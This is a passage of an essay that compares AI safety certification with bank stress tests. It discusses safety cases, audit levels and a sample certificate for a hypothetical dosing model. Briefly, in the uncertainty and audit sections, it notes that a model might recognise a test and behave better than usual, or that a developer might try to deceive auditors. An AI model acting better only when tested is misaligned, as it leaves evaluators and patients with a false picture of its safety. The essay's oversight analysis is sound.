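Confidence can keep a solvent bank from failing by preventing a run, but it does not make an AI system safer. A system that tends to recommend dangerous doses of a drug will do so whether or not doctors trust it.

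Too much confidence in a certificate can increase harm. Suppose a hospital writes 200,000 prescriptions a year with an AI tool that recommends a dangerous dose in one case out of 1,000. Pharmacists who check carefully catch 95% of these 200 errors, so ten reach patients. If the pharmacists relax because the tool is certified and catch only 70%, 60 errors reach patients, although the tool is no worse than before. Lenient AI certification also lacks a defence that some economists give for lenient bank tests, which is that they can prevent runs while weak banks recover. A developer can repair a faulty AI system without the public believing in it in the meantime.

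An AI failure may also harm people who never relied on the system's safety certificate. Patients rarely know which software suggested their dose, and criminals can use an AI model to attack a company that has never bought one. Bank failures hurt outsiders too, through higher taxes and lost credit. But a bank's lenders can put pressure on it by withdrawing their money, while many potential victims of an AI system are not its customers and have no similar way to press for changes. Detailed disclosure therefore protects buyers better than it protects everyone else.

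An AI authority's job is easier than a bank regulator's in one way, because it can restrict a model without causing anything like a bank run. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, and the model still worked when the Commerce Department lifted its controls 18 days later. A bank that locked out its depositors for 18 days would probably lose most of them when it reopened. An AI authority therefore has a much weaker excuse for hiding bad news.

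Restrictions still have a drawback, which grows as more hospitals and companies organise their work around the same model. They also have little effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### What Microsoft's study took from the banks

In December 2024 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI brought together independent experts to study how eight other fields test risky products. Kathryn Judge, a law professor, wrote the case study on banks, *The Evolving Use of Bank Stress Tests*. Microsoft has a stake in the subject because it sells AI systems, and in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) it announced testing partnerships with CAISI and the British institute.

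Judge argues that the benefits of stress tests depend on the conditions under which regulators run them. In 2009, American regulators could base the scenario on hardships the economy already faced, and the public backstop made them willing to be rigorous. For AI, the equivalent of a backstop would be legal power to restrict a system and a plan for the people who depend on it.

Judge also points out that banks' own stress tests give regulators separate evidence of how well a bank manages its risks. SVB's managers responded to bad results by changing an assumption about deposits, which was a warning about the managers as well as the bonds. An AI authority could similarly learn how well a developer manages risk from how it responds to its own bad results, even if the authority does not trust the developer's scores.

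Microsoft published its own reading of the case studies in June 2025, in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. It groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity as fields where testing may serve more to provide insight into risk than to trigger enforcement. This is a fair description of the European tests without pass marks, but it fits the American ones less well. Judge writes that regulators usually require a bank that does badly to build up capital by cutting payments to shareholders. AI developers have an interest in tests with few consequences, so this part of Microsoft's reading deserves some suspicion.

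Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at Microsoft, gave more useful advice on presenting results in a July 2025 episode of the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. She said that people who use a test result need to understand its limitations and why it may not hold in a particular setting.

### Safety cases

A certificate also needs an argument that connects the test results to the conclusion. Engineers in dangerous industries call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and researchers at AISI have drafted templates.

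A safety case is useful to a certifier mainly because it spells out the steps in the argument that a test score leaves out. A developer might argue that its model cannot help with a serious cyberattack because it failed a hacking test. That conclusion follows only if the test was as hard as a real attack, the model had good enough tools, and it was trying to succeed. An examiner can then ask for evidence on each point.

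Feakins and colleagues, from the older field of safety engineering, find most AI safety cases too thin because they concentrate on the moment of release and treat a system as safe if the developer could not find anything wrong with it. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash would not be enough. They also criticise an AI safety case template that supports a claim of "no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack with evidence but no argument. Such work could lead to "paper safety", in which the document is used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

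The aircraft comparison sets a high standard for AI developers. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing, but nobody can yet predict from a description of a large language model's training how it will behave, so evidence from development is weaker for AI. It is still worth having, because Anthropic's experiments with ethical dilemmas showed that two models with the same low rate of misbehaviour can differ greatly in new situations, depending on how the developer trained them.

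Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases altogether. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development. This is a good answer if the safety case's writer is willing to include unfavourable evidence, but a developer that wants to release a product has a strong reason not to look for it.

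One remedy is to have someone else argue that the system is dangerous, in what some AI researchers call a risk case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because Britain's Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered risk cases and rejected them. BlackRock's work on the Irish banks suggests that an opposing estimate can still be valuable.

### The parts of a defensible verdict

An authority should begin with a claim precise enough that its tests could have proved it wrong. Banco Popular's 2016 stress test result was a claim about capital, but the bank ran out of cash the next year. "Safe" is even vaguer than "resilient". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists narrower options, including claims that hold only within defined operating boundaries and arguments that a system is no worse than some baseline. Such a comparison is only as reassuring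 as its baseline, since a model can be much safer than its rivals and still be unfit for use in a hospital.

The verdict also has to identify the model version, the software and tools around it, and the people who will use it. Otherwise readers will apply the verdict to systems that nobody tested, as they could have applied the 2010 bank stress test results to Anglo Irish Bank, which was not included. Testing the whole product is harder than testing the model inside it, and Craig Deckard thinks best practice for product testing is even less developed. She cites a pilot in Singapore that paired testers with companies already using AI in their products.

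Readers of a certificate need to know how hard the tests were, including how many attempts and what tools the testers allowed. AIB passed an "adverse" scenario whose growth assumptions were soon close to the official forecast. But even a severe scenario does not guarantee a demanding test. An article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) argues that bank tests have remained predictable and reassuring despite increasingly severe scenarios, partly because of optimistic modelling assumptions. It uses the Bank of England's 2021 test as its example and warns that such exercises are becoming "implicit certification".

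The article recommends more reverse stress tests. AI testers could begin with a patient who receives ten times the right dose and search for circumstances in which the system would recommend that dose. They should publish the method but not necessarily the test cases, since developers could train on the cases. Another Systemic Risk Centre article from the same month generally favours more disclosure in banking but similarly warns that strategic behaviour can make it excessive.

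The authority should also separate what it checked from what the developer told it. Slovenia's two largest banks looked sound in the EBA's 2011 test, but not after outsiders examined their loans. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system through the developer's programming interface, with limited private information. More extensive audits take months and include internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the system's inner workings. At the highest level, auditors verify continuously, understand the company's computing hardware, and look for attempts to deceive them.

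These levels express how confident the auditors can be in their conclusion, not how safe the system is. A level-four audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model is dangerous. If an authority used such levels on a certificate, it would have to make this very clear, because many buyers would assume that a higher level means a safer system.

A list of what a test left out is most useful when it names the risks readers would expect the test to cover. For Dexia, that risk was a loss of funding. For a medical tool, it might be use on children, which a buyer could easily assume the testers had included.

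An AI authority should also state how uncertain its verdict is, which was missing from Bankia's bare pass in 2011. The authority can report sampling error as a range or an upper limit. It has no comparable formula for the chance that a model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, so it should describe that uncertainty in words.

A certificate should also have an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing a test whose mortgage model nobody had updated. But the list is useless if nobody looks for evidence of those events. Craig Deckard reports that drug companies do not always carry out the tests that regulators require after a medicine goes on sale, partly because the system emphasizes approval so heavily. Software companies often pay outsiders who find security flaws, and an AI authority could offer similar rewards for evidence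 that a certificate is wrong.

Finally, the authority should explain what it can do after a bad result. SVB's supervisors found many problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time. If an AI authority can only ask the developer to make changes, buyers should know that before they rely on its certificate.

### A certificate for a fictional model

Larkspur 3.1 is a hypothetical AI model that suggests drug doses in hospitals. A certifier could announce, "Larkspur is certified safe." A more limited certificate might be headed "Tested for suggesting adult doses that a pharmacist then approves" and contain the following statements.

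| Part | Statement by the authority |
|---|---|
| Claim | In our tests, the system suggested a dangerous dose for 2 of 3,000 prescriptions. |
| Version and use | We tested Larkspur 3.1 in one prescribing program, for adult inpatients only. A pharmacist must approve every dose. |
| Severity | We drew the cases at random from six hospitals' records. In a separate 200-hour search, our testers found four ways to obtain a dangerous dose by entering misleading notes. |
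| Independent checks | We chose the cases and ran the tests. We did not verify the developer's description of the training data. |
| Omissions | We did not test doses for children or pregnant patients, use without a pharmacist, or the model's ability to help hackers. |
| Uncertainty | The failure rate in similar cases could be as high as 0.21%, at 95% confidence. It could be higher if the model recognised our tests. |
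| Withdrawal | This certificate lasts 12 months. It ends sooner if the developer changes the model or if hospitals find more than one dangerous suggestion per 500 prescriptions. |
| Powers | We can order hospitals to stop using the system within a day. We have no power over other products that contain the model. |

The 0.21% comes from the same reasoning as the limit for a test without failures. If the true failure rate is p, testers should expect λ = 3,000p failures, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is approximately:

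e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

This drops to 5% when λ is about 6.3, so p is 0.21%. The best single estimate is lower, at 2/3,000, or about 0.07%.

A hospital buyer who saw only the short notice could reasonably put Larkspur on the children's ward and decide that the pharmacists' checks were unnecessary. With the longer one, the buyer can estimate how many dangerous doses would reach patients at a hospital with 200,000 adult prescriptions a year. Larkspur would probably suggest about 130 dangerous doses, and possibly as many as 420. If pharmacists caught 95% of them, about seven would reach patients, or 21 at the upper limit.

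The buyer can then compare this with the hospital's current record. If doctors working without the system prescribe a dangerous dose in 0.5% of cases, they make 1,000 such errors a year, and 50 get past the pharmacists. Larkspur looks like an improvement even at the upper limit. But with 420 dangerous suggestions, that advantage would disappear if the pharmacists became less careful and caught about 88% of them instead of 95%. The hospital therefore has to monitor the pharmacists as well as the software.

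A minister could use the short notice to claim in a speech that the government has made sure AI in hospitals is safe, and also to justify postponing legislation. From the longer notice, the minister could conclude only that one version of the system did fairly well at one supervised task, which is no reason to worry less about hackers.

If 50 hospitals of the same size adopted Larkspur, they would write ten million prescriptions a year with it, and the upper limit would be 21,000 dangerous suggestions. They would also share any fault the testers had missed. The authority might order all 50 to switch the system off within a day, so the minister would need to make sure that hospitals could manage without it.

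### Objections to a limited verdict

Many people would read only the heading, and some would shorten even that to "passed", much as the licence decision on Fable 5 came to be called an approval. An authority can reduce the damage by writing a heading that stays true when quoted alone. It can also forbid developers to advertise the certificate without naming the version and use it covers, and correct them publicly if they do, but it cannot stop newspapers or politicians from oversimplifying.

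If the authority publishes its data without a verdict, others may supply one. After the EBA dropped its pass and fail labels, outsiders applied their own pass mark. If an authority published only tables about Larkspur, the developer's sales staff would probably write the summary that hospitals read.

The Systemic Risk Centre's warning about implicit certification still applies, because supervisors who feel obliged to reassure people may stop looking for unwelcome surprises. An authority can both reassure people and look for surprises if it keeps the two jobs separate. It can give a verdict on a narrow question that it has tested well, and publish exploratory findings on other risks without a verdict. Where it has no adequate test, it should say that it has reached no conclusion, so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval.

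Demanding tests could also keep useful systems out of hospitals. Microsoft's reading of the eight case studies is that strict testing before release, as in aviation and medicine, offers strong assurance but can be expensive and slow to adapt. If the authority insisted on 95% confidence that Larkspur's failure rate was below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Larkspur would almost certainly not manage that, and the strict standard would then harm patients by leaving the hospital with its doctors' 1,000 dangerous prescriptions a year.

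The pass mark for a tool like Larkspur should therefore depend on what people would otherwise use. This argument works well for accidents in ordinary work, where a hospital can measure its present error rate. It is much weaker for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a hospital's gains do not compensate the victims and one failure could outweigh all the benefits. An authority could reasonably approve the hospital product while keeping much stricter conditions on access to the underlying model.

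The harm from a mistaken certificate also depends on its legal effects, such as the defence against lawsuits proposed in California's SB 813. Suppose an authority wrongly certifies a system that will cause $10 million of damage a year, and the developer could halve this by spending $3 million on monitoring. A developer that has to pay for all the damage will buy the monitoring, because it cuts its liability by $5 million. If the certificate lets the developer defeat 80% of claims by value, its liability is only $2 million and monitoring would cut that by only $1 million, so it will not buy the monitoring. The damage then stays at $10 million, and victims bear $8 million of it.

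If the authority was right and the system causes only $1 million of damage a year, the monitoring is not worth buying with or without legal protection. Victims then bear $800,000 of losses because of the certificate, a tenth of what they would bear if the authority was wrong. Legal protection therefore does the most harm when the certificate is wrong, and much of that harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision to trust the system.

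The promise of protection might still persuade developers to submit to tests that the authority cannot make compulsory, which is an advantage where testing is voluntary, as in the United States and Britain. Legislators could keep some of this advantage while limiting the defence to the exact version and use on the certificate. A developer could not then use Larkspur's certificate for adult doses to defend itself against the parents of a child. Legislators could also end the defence if the developer withheld evidence or the authority withdrew its approval, and require developers to carry insurance that pays victims even when the defence succeeds.
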